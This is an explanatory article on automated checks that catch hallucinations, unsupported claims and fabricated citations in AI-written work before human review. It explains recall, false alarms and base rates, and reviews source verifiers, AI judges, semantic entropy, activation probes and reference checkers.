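# Automated checks for hallucinations and faults in AI-generated work before human review, and how many errors they catch

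## What the checks look for and how their success is measured

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write first drafts of reports, court filings, medical notes, spreadsheets and software. The drafts read smoothly even when they are wrong, so many organisations run automatic checks on them before a person reviews them. A check can be a small program that looks up every cited work in a library database, or a second language model that compares the draft with its sources. Both produce flags, which mark places where something may be wrong.

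Usually, an AI first drafts the deliverable, which is the finished work that someone will use, and automated checks then flag possible faults. Some systems send the flagged passages back to a model, which rewrites them before anyone sees them. A person then reviews the result, and somebody releases it. In law, releasing the work carries a personal duty. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes a model rule that New York's court system issued in 2026 and that individual judges may adopt. Under this rule, anyone who files a document drafted with AI must review it carefully and make sure it contains no fictitious cases, and their signature certifies that they did. The rule does not include information about how often the tool fails or how easy its failures are to spot.

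### The kinds of fault

People use "hallucination" for two faults that need different checks: invented facts and statements that their source does not support. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found invented facts when they audited three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. Two of the three added physical examinations to the notes of telephone calls. An unsupported statement, however, can be true. For example, a summary of a company's annual report might give the chief executive's correct age when the report never mentions it. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, therefore separate whether a statement is true from whether the designated source supports it. A verifier (a program or model that checks whether a claim has support) that is given only the annual report will flag the correct age, and will pass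 any mistake that the summary copied from the report.

References to works that do not exist have turned up even in reports that consultancies sold to governments. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) built a test set of 2,526 bibliography entries with 14 types of fake. These range from wholly invented papers with plausible titles, through real authors paired with a title they never wrote, to real titles with a word or two changed. Whether a real paper listed under the wrong conference counts as a fake is disputed, and the answer changes which verifier ranks first.

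AI-generated text can copy a number incorrectly or miscalculate it. For example, it may correctly state that revenue rose from $50 million to $54 million but report the growth as 12% instead of 8%. Reasoning can also be faulty when it starts from true statements, as when a text concludes that advertising raised sales because both rose last year. Code can crash, as when a function that averages a column is given an empty one, or it can run and return the wrong answer.

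Omissions are harder to detect than any of these. A legal brief may leave out the appeal-court decision that controls the case even though every sentence in it is correct. Williams points out that nothing in the text reveals the gap, and a reviewer can find it only by redoing the research. AI judges, which are general language models prompted to grade other output, also have trouble with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge designs on pairs of clinical notes, one clean and one with a single error, and measured how reliably each judge gave the flawed note the lower score. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions, where random guessing would score 0.5.

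### Recall, false alarms and the base rate

Four rates describe a check. Recall is the share of real errors that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that it flags. Research papers often call recall the "detection rate" or "true positive rate", and the false-alarm rate the "false positive rate". Precision is the share of flags that point to a real error. The base rate is the share of items that are wrong before any check runs. An escaped error is one that remains in the deliverable after all checks and human review.

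An invented example shows how these measures fit together. An AI drafts a report containing 1,000 claims, of which 40 are false, a base rate of 4%. The check has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so it flags 32 of the 40 false claims and 96 of the 960 correct ones. The reviewer receives 128 flags, a quarter of which mark real errors, and 8 errors remain among the 872 unflagged claims. In a second case, a better model writes the draft and only 4 claims are false, while the check stays the same. The fractions in the table are averages over many such drafts.

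| | 40 false claims | 4 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors flagged | 32 | 3.2 |
| Correct claims flagged by mistake | 96 | 99.6 |
| Total flags | 128 | 102.8 |
| Precision | 25% | 3.1% |
| Errors left among unflagged claims | 8 of 872 | 0.8 of 897.2 |

The draft has improved tenfold and the reviewer's pile of flags has shrunk by a fifth. Each real error used to cost the reviewer 4 flags and now costs 32. The general formula is

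precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)).

When errors are rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless the false-alarm rate is tiny. As a rule of thumb, most flags are right only if the false-alarm rate is lower than recall times the base rate. For the better draft, it would have to be below about 0.3%.

The reviewer may still find the 8 unflagged errors in the first draft, so they are not yet escaped errors. But the reviewer may dismiss some of the 32 correct flags, particularly after reading dozens of wrong ones.

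The collapse in precision shows up in real data. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find false claims in peer reviews, the reports that scientists write on papers submitted to a conference. They built it on the open model Qwen3-32B and trained it on reviews with planted errors. Its precision was 87% on a test set where about half the reviews held a planted error. Two experts then read 1,161 real, human-written reviews against the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found 20 false claims, a base rate of about 1.7%. The detector caught all 20 but flagged 272 reviews, so its precision was 7%. Claude Opus 4.7, prompted but not specially trained, caught 17 of the 20 with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, or roughly three false alarms in the whole set. A check can therefore stay precise when errors are rare, though 20 cases are too few to rank the two models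 on recall.

A precision figure is of little use outside the material it was measured on. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) explains that precision depends on how common errors are in the items tested, and that only recall and the false-alarm rate carry over to other material. If nearly every item is a real error, even a very poor detector will have near-perfect precision. Kim and colleagues calculate the effect for Claude Opus 4.7 as a reference checker, using results from September 2026. With a recall of 90.6% and a false-alarm rate of 15.4%, its precision would be 72% if 30% of references were fake, 11% if 2% were, and 3% if 0.5% were.

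Neither rate depends arithmetically on the base rate, but both can shift with the material and the set-up, so they may not carry over. In a test of four models on 150 references, Kim and colleagues found that rewording the prompt alone moved a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. The invented example also assumes recall stays at 80% for the better draft, which is optimistic if the errors a better model still makes are the subtle ones.

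### Three ways to learn the true number of errors

Calculating any of these rates requires an answer key, which ordinary work lacks. Researchers create one in three ways, each of which leaves something unknown.

Evaluators can test a check by planting errors in a text. They change a number or a name or delete a fact, record the place, and count how many of the changes the check flags. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) explains that this is practical because natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model, and expensive to label. Planting gives a clear measure of recall on the planted errors, but these may not resemble the errors that models make unprompted. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in research papers, acknowledges that it spread them evenly over categories, while real errors may cluster in the kinds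 that AI systems miss. It also does not measure false alarms.

A test built only on edited references can overstate or understate how well a checker performs. In the *HALLMARK* data, GPT-5.1 caught 85% of the fake references that the researchers made by editing a real entry, but only 66% of those that a language model had written to look plausible, so a test using only edits would overstate its performance. The same test would understate the performance of a rule-based checker that caught every entry with several defects but only 75% of those with one, because 79% of the fake references collected from published papers had more than one wrong field, against 13% of the edited ones. *OptArgus* (2026), which tests a detector of faults in AI-written optimisation models, adds that a single natural output may contain several errors that interact, whereas planted tests have one error at a time.

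The text may already contain errors before any are planted. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written reference notes against the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections. An experimenter who assumes the original was correct will count a correct flag on one of these existing errors as a false alarm. Omissions are also hard to plant. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely from a note, 44% failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

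The second method is to have experts audit the flags, which measures precision directly and on natural errors. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, the authors reviewed all 316 issues that an AI checker flagged in 60 papers. They measured recall separately, with 90 planted mistakes in 15 papers, because an audit of flags doesn't reveal the errors the checker missed. When researchers treat the errors found among the flags as the full list, recall comes out too high. In the invented example, auditors who read all 128 flags find 32 errors. If those are the only known errors, the check appears to have caught 32 out of 32. Adding another check only partly corrects this. If it finds 4 of the 8 missing errors, the first check's recall appears to be 32 out of 36, or 89%, when it is actually 80%.

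The remaining method fills that gap by having experts judge a random sample of the items that the check accepted, without knowing its verdicts. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), an internist did this for 100 claims in an audit of the cardiology pipeline. Small samples can miss rare errors. With 8 errors among 872 accepted claims, a random sample of 100 contains about one error on average and has a nearly 40% chance of containing none. The method also misses omissions, because a missing statement can't be sampled. Reading every item avoids the sampling problem, but the two experts who did so in the peer-review study read more than a thousand reviews to find 20 errors.

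All three methods also depend on what the judges count as an error. In the scribe audit by Fox and colleagues, a panel of two AI models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, had to confirm each candidate error. A physician then judged 30 candidates blind, upholding 20 of the 21 that the panel had confirmed but also finding genuine failures in all 9 that it had rejected. Those 9 came from rejections the panel had rated important, so they may not represent rejections in general, but they show how strict the panel's standard was. When the researchers kept the model and the evidence fixed and changed only the instruction, the share of candidates confirmed went from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a confirmed failure.

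Long documents are even harder to label. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) gives length as one reason why few test sets have long source texts, and finds that labelling mistakes hurt detectors' performance.

### What accuracy and F1 leave out

Many papers report a single number for a check, such as accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. When errors are rare, a program that never flags anything has high accuracy. On the invented draft with 40 false claims, such a program gets 96% of its verdicts right, compared with 89.6% for the check.

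F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Because it depends on precision, it changes with the base rate, so the same check scores 0.38 on the first invented draft and 0.06 on the second. Checks with nearly equal F1 scores can also create very different amounts of work for reviewers. In results from May 2026, Kim and colleagues report an F1 of 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.73 for DeepSeek-V3.2, on a set where just over half the references were fake. Their false-alarm rates were 14.6% and 70.2%. At the measured rates, if 20 of 1,000 references were fake, Llama would raise about 155 flags and miss 8 of the fakes, while DeepSeek would raise about 706 and miss 2. A conference with two volunteers might reasonably choose a different model from a publisher facing a lawsuit, and F1 would not help either of them choose.

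A single overall score can also hide differences in how well a check detects each kind of fault. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared an automatic detector of wrong numbers in financial text with human labels on 50 samples. The detector missed 1.1% of the overt errors and 46.6% of the magnitude errors, such as a bare "3.3 billion" without support in the source. F1 also doesn't account for severity, so a misspelled name counts as much as a fabricated court case.

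Even the count of errors depends on the unit. The scribe audit confirmed 618 findings, or roughly 265 distinct errors after the researchers grouped repeats, and these affected 31.3% of the 565 notes. Belikova and Rykov scored the same detector output against labels for characters, words, names and whole sentences, and got results from 0.27 to 1.00.

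## Checking statements against source documents and against repeated answers

Much AI-written work is based on documents that someone supplied or a search found, such as a contract, news stories or database output. A source check compares each statement in the work with those documents. When there are no such documents, a program can ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree.

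### From a sentence to a verdict

An AI-written summary of a news story contained the sentence "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The story supports the prison term but not the arrest date. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) ran the sentence through a typical source check, which splits a text into claims, finds relevant passages, scores the support for each claim and flags claims with low scores.

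The sentence makes two claims, one about the date and one about the prison term, and a good splitter would separate them. The rule-based splitter in this test did not, so the verifier gave the half-true sentence a single support score of 0.00. A reviewer who sees that flag can't tell that the prison term is correct. Splitting can also cause errors, because "She was arrested on March 26" no longer identifies the woman once it stands alone. If the story mentions two women, the verifier may compare the claim with facts about the wrong one.

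Some checkers avoid this by keeping the surrounding text. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits long research reports into segments and extracts the statements that contain numbers, dates, places or people. Its checking agent, an AI model that can search the web, then receives each statement along with the whole segment it came from.

The next step is to find passages relevant to the claim. A common method, TF-IDF, ranks passages by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight. It would easily find the passage on the prison term, because both texts contain "15 years in prison". But if the story had reported the arrest as "police took her into custody last Thursday", that passage would share almost no words with the claim and could rank low. A verifier that received only the top few passages would then flag a correct date. A missing passage can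 also hide an error, for example when a story gives a wrong date early on and corrects it further down. Mulakkayala and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the verifier the full source text for every claim, which is practical for a news story but much less practical for a thousand-page court record.

The verifier then judges the claim contradicted if the story dates the arrest to March 28, or unsupported if the story gives no date. Researchers use conflicting names for these two cases. Chen and colleagues call a conflict with the source an "intrinsic" hallucination, while the makers of HaluGate, a detector described below, call it "extrinsic".

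Many verifiers return a number instead of a label, and somebody has to choose the threshold below which a claim gets a flag. In the test by Mulakkayala and colleagues, the open model Qwen-2.5-32B had to answer whether the source supports the claim, and the score came from the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers:

P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No")).

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" a probability of 0.54, the claim's score is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.54) = 0.10. The checker flagged every claim that scored below 0.50. The scores can be used to rank claims, but a score of 0.90 doesn't mean that 90% of claims with that score are supported.

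### Entailment models, word-level detectors and AI judges

An entailment model is a small language model trained on pairs of texts. It labels a pair "entailment" if the first text implies the second, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the second, and "neutral" if it does neither. Given the passage about the prison term and the claim about the arrest date, it should return "neutral". Such models run quickly and need little compute, but they use only the passage they are given, so the label can be wrong if the retrieval step misses the relevant passage.

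Word-level detectors don't need a splitter. They read the source, question and answer together and label every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer. In the arrest sentence, a good detector would mark "March 26" but not the prison term. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes HaluGate, a detector for companies that run their own models with the open-source software vLLM. In its example, a database gave the Eiffel Tower's construction dates as 1887–1889 and its height as 330 metres, but the model answered 1950 and 500 metres. HaluGate marks tokens it classifies as unsupported with at least 0.8 confidence, joins neighbouring ones into spans, and passes each span to an entailment model. That model removes the flag if the source supports the span, and otherwise labels the span as contradicted or unverifiable.

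The whole process typically adds 76 milliseconds. The word-level stage alone has an F1 of 59%. It misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags are wrong. The entailment stage can remove wrong flags but can't add missing ones, so the full pipeline can't catch more than about half of the hallucinations. When the model answers from memory without calling a tool, HaluGate has nothing to check the answer against and marks it as unverified.

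An AI judge needs a prompt but no training. According to vLLM, using GPT-4 as a judge takes 2 to 5 seconds and costs 1 to 3 cents per request. Judges differ widely in strictness. Mulakkayala and colleagues gave three of them the same 916 answers after a round of automatic rewriting. Qwen-2.5-32B flagged unsupported content in 65.2% of the answers, and Gemma-2-27B did so in 97.7%.

Trained detectors also vary from one training run to the next. The same researchers trained a detector based on the older model Llama-2 five times at each of two sizes, changing only the random starting point. At each size, one of the five runs produced no usable output. Among the remaining runs, the larger model scored about 4 points of F1 higher, but that difference could be due to chance. A published score from a single training run may therefore be higher than a typical run would produce.

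### What a claim verifier caught on RAGTruth

RAGTruth is a public collection of AI-written answers and summaries in which people have marked the unsupported passages. Mulakkayala and colleagues used it to test their claim verifier on 6,921 claims, of which 1,206 overlapped a marked passage. The verifier flagged 1,035 of those 1,206 claims, a recall of 0.858. It also flagged 1,549 claims that did not overlap a marked passage, so 1,035 of its 2,584 flags were correct, a precision of 0.401.

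The verifier flagged 1,549 of the 5,715 supported claims (6,921 − 1,206), a false-alarm rate of about 27%. The table shows how the results change with the threshold.

| Flag claims scoring below | Claims flagged | Unsupported claims caught | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,050 | 952 | 78.9% | 19.2% | 46.4% |
| 0.50 | 2,584 | 1,035 | 85.8% | 27.1% | 40.1% |
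| 0.70 | 2,859 | 1,059 | 87.8% | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| 0.90 | 3,315 | 1,098 | 91.0% | 38.8% | 33.1% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.10 removes 451 false alarms but misses 83 more errors. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.90 catches 63 more errors but adds 668 false alarms, or about 10.6 for each additional error caught. Neither change fixes the low precision, because most false alarms score far below 0.50. Of the 1,549 supported claims that the verifier flagged at that threshold, 1,098 scored below 0.10.

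False alarms also become more likely as a text makes more claims. The answers averaged nearly nine claims each, so even an answer without any fault was likely to be flagged at least once. The system edited 83.5% of the 176 test answers that human annotators had marked as clean.

Some of these false alarms may be real errors that the annotators overlooked, and the matching of claims to marked passages is only approximate (another 1,005 claims could not be matched). The sample is also unusual because every claim came from an answer that a separate detector had already flagged, which helps explain why 17% of the claims were unsupported. If the verifier kept the same recall and false-alarm rate on a draft where 2% of claims were unsupported, about 6% of its flags would be correct.

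### Long sources and unreliable answer keys

The sources in RAGTruth are short. Chen and colleagues presented a harder test set, TRIVIA+, at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. It contains 3,224 answers to questions about supplied texts. The texts average 9,300 characters and run up to 94,000. The answers came from Gemma-7b, Mixtral 8x7b and an unnamed commercial model from 2024, and 35% of them contained something that the text contradicts or doesn't mention.

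A plain AI judge did best on this set. Chen and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 3.5 to decide whether each answer was faithful to its source, with a recall of 82% and a precision of 60%. Given the share of unfaithful answers in the set, it wrongly flagged roughly 29% of the faithful ones. Its F1 was 0.69, against 0.66 for a Mistral-7B model the researchers had trained on labelled examples. Giving the judge three worked examples, or running its prompt through an automatic prompt improver, didn't raise the score. Earlier research had found that trained detectors beat AI judges, and the researchers suggest that stronger models and their own careful prompt explain the change. The judge they tested is more than two years old, so newer ones may well do better.

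Every detector did worse on longer sources. The trained detector's F1 fell from 0.73 on sources shorter than 1,000 characters to 0.50 on sources longer than 5,000, while the judge's fell from 0.71 to 0.62. A different mix of good and bad answers among the long texts could explain part of the drop, but the judge clearly lost less than the trained detector. ReDeEP, a research method that examines how a model distributes its attention over the source, could not process 14% to 22% of the answers because the texts were too long.

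The trained detector had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, an older test set for which researchers had told a model to write wrong answers. On natural errors, its F1 was only 0.67 in RAGTruth and 0.66 in TRIVIA+. Deliberately wrong answers evidently have a recognisable style, which a detector can learn without learning to compare an answer with its source, so a high score on an easy test can be misleading.

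The human annotators struggled with the long texts too. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six labels for each sample. When they deliberately corrupted about 15% of the training labels, the trained detector's F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.63–0.64.

Errors in the answer key distorted the measured scores far more. The judge given three worked examples had an F1 of 0.93 against labels from an AI model, but 0.69 against human labels. A company that evaluates its AI judge with another AI's labels may therefore measure little more than how much the two models agree.

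### Research reports without a single source

A research report that an AI agent compiles from the web is hard to check against its citations alone, because many of its claims have no citation or combine several papers, and a cited source may be outdated or disputed. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepFact-Eval, a checker that compares each claim with the wider literature instead of only the works that the report cites.

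The checker first reads the whole report to learn what each claim refers to, then writes several different search queries. It summarises the documents it finds and asks follow-up questions about each one, because a summary often leaves out the detail on which a claim depends. If the evidence is still too thin, it searches again. Otherwise, it returns a verdict with reasons. It judges whole sentences, which avoids errors from splitting them into separate claims but means that one unsupported detail counts against the entire sentence.

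DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 gave the right verdict on 83.4% of 621 claims from 15 reports. Older pipelines match claims against short search excerpts, and the best of them, FIRE, reached 58.5%. The best earlier research agent, GPT-Researcher, reached 69.1%. With GPT-5, DeepFact-Eval's accuracy was 87.2%.

These checkers fail in very different ways, which accuracy alone does not show. Huang and colleagues report recall for the supported claims, which directly gives the false-alarm rate. The share of unsupported claims that each checker flagged can be estimated from the other published figures.

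| Checker | Accuracy | Unsupported claims flagged (approximate) | Supported claims flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, an older pipeline | 55.9% | 80% | 59% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 60% | 42% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 20% | 1% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 75% | 12% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 87.2% | 80% | 8% |

GPT-Researcher is more accurate than either older pipeline but misses about four out of five unsupported claims. It tends to treat a source as support for a claim if it covers the same topic. SAFE treats a claim as unsupported when its search finds nothing, so it catches as many errors as the best system in the table but also flags most of the correct claims. DeepFact-Eval keeps most of that recall with far fewer false alarms.

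Checking this thoroughly with GPT-4.1 cost $1.16 per claim, or about $230 for a report with 200 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowered the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76.3%.

Huang and colleagues had first tested whether experts could label the claims correctly. They recruited PhD-level specialists, each with a peer-reviewed paper in the relevant field, and let them choose the reports they felt most confident about. Among the claims to be labelled, the researchers hid some that they already knew to be correct or incorrect. The experts labelled 60.8% of these correctly. About four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so an expert who rejected every claim would have scored around 80%.

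In each of three further rounds, an AI checker challenged the labels it disagreed with and submitted its evidence, and the experts decided which side had the stronger case. In this role, their accuracy on the hidden claims rose substantially, to 90.9%.

This procedure weakens the comparison above, because DeepFact-Eval was the challenger in two of the three rounds and its arguments helped shape the key later used to grade it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revisions can tune a test to the challenger's way of reasoning, so they also tried DeepFact-Eval on test sets it had no part in making. It agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact and 82.0% in Factcheck-Bench, so its high score is unlikely to come only from the revised key.

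### Measuring disagreement between repeated answers

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can bring different answers. If a model has no real information about the arrest date, it may answer March 26 once and April 2 the next time. Comparing the wording alone doesn't work because "March 26" and "It happened on the 26th of March" are the same answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) presents a solution, and most later work on the subject uses its method as a baseline.

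To check a longer text, the method first turns each claim into questions that the claim would answer, such as "When was the woman arrested?" It puts each question to the model several times and sorts the answers into clusters by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which an entailment model or a prompted language model decides. The semantic entropy is then

SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c),

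where the sum runs over the clusters c and P(c) is the probability of an answer in that cluster. The standard version calculates P(c) from the probabilities that the model gave to its own words. A simpler version takes the share of answers in each cluster, which works even if a company offers its model only as a chat service, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performs about as well.

If five of ten answers give March 26, three give March 28 and two give April 2, the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03. The entropy of ten answers ranges from 0, when they all have the same meaning, to ln 10, or 2.30, when they all differ. The user picks a cut-off and treats any claim with higher entropy as doubtful.

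Detectors of this kind are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Across five question sets and models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over the exact wording and 0.70 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

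Clustering can cause false alarms. When asked for the launch date of BSkyB's digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these into separate clusters and reported a hallucination, although the answers were compatible and the year was right. Questions with several good answers can also cause false alarms. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) points out that if N answers are equally valid, a well-informed model may give each of them equally often, for an entropy of ln N. A request to name a large French city, with five equally likely answers, would score 1.61 and look more suspicious than the arrest date.

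### Errors that the model repeats

If a model gives the same wrong date ten times, the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not meant for this case. They designed it to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and they exclude errors that a model has learned from bad training data or produces through faulty reasoning.

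Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this exclusion matters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. When Llama 3.1 8B answered science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied and 0.46 for self-consistent ones, which is worse than guessing (0.5). Samples for self-consistent errors never disagree, while samples for some correct answers disagree a little, so the method rates the errors as less likely to be wrong than those correct answers.

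In the Qwen and Llama families, Tan and colleagues found that errors that vary between repeated answers became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

Reasoning before answering can make a model's wrong answers more likely to be identical. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched on and off. On competition mathematics, the chance that two wrong answers from the 32-billion-parameter model were identical rose from 30% without reasoning to 49% with it. The chance rose in all ten comparisons. The models were also wrong less often with reasoning, and the two effects roughly cancelled out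 for majority voting over eight answers. A reviewer gets fewer errors from a reasoning model, but agreement between its answers is weaker evidence that a given answer is right.

Some further results from 2026 point the same way:

- *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked at answers to which a model had assigned a probability of at least 95%. In one class of confident errors, over 68% survived ten resamplings, and the agreement between samples separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B.
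- Althoubi reports a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on difficult science questions even when more than 80% of its samples agreed. The data came from students' runs that didn't record the exact model version, so the figure is a rough one.
- Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tried to use entropy to decide which biomedical questions Ministral 8B should answer. No cut-off brought the share of wrong answers below 15% unless the system refused almost everything.

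The last result matters most for a deliverable because it means that a stricter threshold doesn't fix the method. Once a system has refused every question on which its answers vary, the remaining errors and the correct answers all have zero entropy, so the method can't tell them apart. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Position* that methods of this kind in general are only clustering algorithms that measure a model's stability, not its correctness.

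Agreement between repeated answers still helps somewhat in detecting errors. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) ranked many methods on Qwen3 and Llama models that reasoned before answering, and methods based on agreement between samples ranked highest. The signal's usefulness depends heavily on the test. *BEACON* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.60 for semantic entropy alone and 0.82 for a combination of 31 signals.

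When text has a source, checking it against that source works better than sampling repeated answers alone. Chen and colleagues also tested SelfCheckGPT, which generates further answers and looks for contradictions between them. On questions from RAGTruth, with Claude Sonnet 3.5 generating the extra answers, SelfCheckGPT had a recall of 92% and a precision of 21%. When the same model acted as a judge with access to the source, recall was 86% and precision was 48%.

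### Signals from inside the model

As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called internal activations, for every token. A probe is a small program that learns from labelled examples which patterns in these numbers accompany errors. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of error. A probe needs no extra samples and no search, so it can flag possible errors while the model is still writing.

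Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. For Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87 and a version that also adjusted the model slightly had 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted to long texts.

These scores depend on labels that Claude 4 Sonnet produced using web search. Obeso and colleagues tested the labelling with planted errors. It caught 729 of 904 (80.6% recall) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 84% of a sample of 50. A probe trained on such labels learns some of their mistakes. The probe also checks only named things and dates, so it could miss a wrong conclusion that uses correct names.

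Probes detect errors that a model repeats better than entropy does, but they are less accurate on these than on errors that vary between answers. In tests by Tan and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, a probe's AUROC fell from 0.92 on science errors that varied to 0.79 on those the model repeated. Adding a probe on a second model that had read the same answer raised the 0.79 to 0.87. This works because different models rarely repeat the same errors. When Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake in only 9.6% of cases.

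The finding about a second model is useful because most organisations can't read the activations of the commercial models they use, but they can run the text through an open model and read its activations instead. Obeso and colleagues likewise found that probes trained on one model could detect hallucinations in the output of others. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, report that signals from an outside model can match or beat those from the model that wrote the text, even when the outside model is smaller.

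Finding the exact token at which a hallucination begins is harder. In a study that tried this, the most precise probe, on the very small model SmolLM2, was right in 54% of its flags and found 23% of the starting points. Probes are better at flagging a suspect passage than at showing a reviewer where the error starts.

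## Checking that cited works exist

A verifier can compare a statement with its source only if the source exists, so many organisations run a separate check that looks up every entry in a bibliography. A real paper can pass this check even if it has nothing to do with the sentence that cites it.

### From a reference to a score

The checker finds the bibliography in a file, usually a PDF, and splits it into entries. It then sorts each entry's text into fields such as title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year and identifier. The most useful identifier is the DOI, a permanent code that leads to a work's official record. But many references have no DOI, and a fake can carry the DOI of a real paper. In tests by Kim and colleagues, a program that only looked up DOIs caught 22% of fake references, with a false-alarm rate of 4%.

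Most checkers therefore also search bibliographic databases and compare the closest matches with the reference, field by field. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe a checker of this kind on the website AtomGPT. The open model gpt-oss-20b splits the reference into fields, and the program searches Semantic Scholar, a free index of more than 200 million papers. It gives each paper it finds a similarity from 0 to 100 for title, authors and journal, and combines them:

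S = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal.

Author similarity is the share of cited authors whose surnames appear on the paper found. The highest S among the papers found determines the citation's label, which is "verified" at 80 or above, "partial" from 60 to below 80, and "likely hallucinated" below 60.

Suppose an AI cites "Okafor, Chen and Lindqvist, Early Detection of Crop Disease from Satellite Images, *Annals of Rural Economics*". In this invented case, the title belongs to a real paper by Moreau, Chen and Silva, while Okafor and Lindqvist come from a second paper and the journal from a third. The title scores 100 because it matches perfectly, the authors score 33.3 because one of the three matches, and the journal scores, say, 20 because the names have little in common. If the program can't read a field, it uses the title's score instead, which here would raise the authors'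 score from 33.3 to 100.

| Fields the program could read | Title points | Author points | Journal points | S | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 60 | 8.3 | 3 | 71.3 | partial |
| Title and authors | 60 | 8.3 | 15 | 83.3 | verified |
| Title and journal | 60 | 25 | 3 | 88.0 | verified |

An exact title match is worth 60 points by itself, so once the search has found the paper with that title, the checker can't label the reference "likely hallucinated", however wrong the other details are.

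Some checkers compare only titles. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HALLUCITECHECKER*, chose this for their tool HalluCiteChecker because bibliographies often shorten author and venue names. The tool accepts a reference if its title is at least 90% identical, character by character, to one in its databases. It would accept the invented reference, even if the title began with "Rapid" instead of "Early", since that changes only 4 of 53 characters. But it is fast, taking about 7 seconds per paper on a recent laptop, and it needs no internet connection, so reviewers can use it on confidential manuscripts that they are not allowed to upload.

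### A test on 100 known fakes

GPTZero scanned the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Its staff confirmed 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers, all of which had passed expert review. Neralla and colleagues ran these citations through the AtomGPT checker, which labelled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". Its recall was 94% if "partial" counts as a flag and 66% if it doesn't.

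Most of the fakes could be recognized by their wrong authors. Average similarity was 62 out of 100 for titles but 8 for authors (among the 78 fakes whose authors the program could read). The formula gives the most weight to the title, the field that fakes imitate best. Swapping the title and author weights would lower the invented crop-disease reference's score from 71 to 48, which counts as "likely hallucinated".

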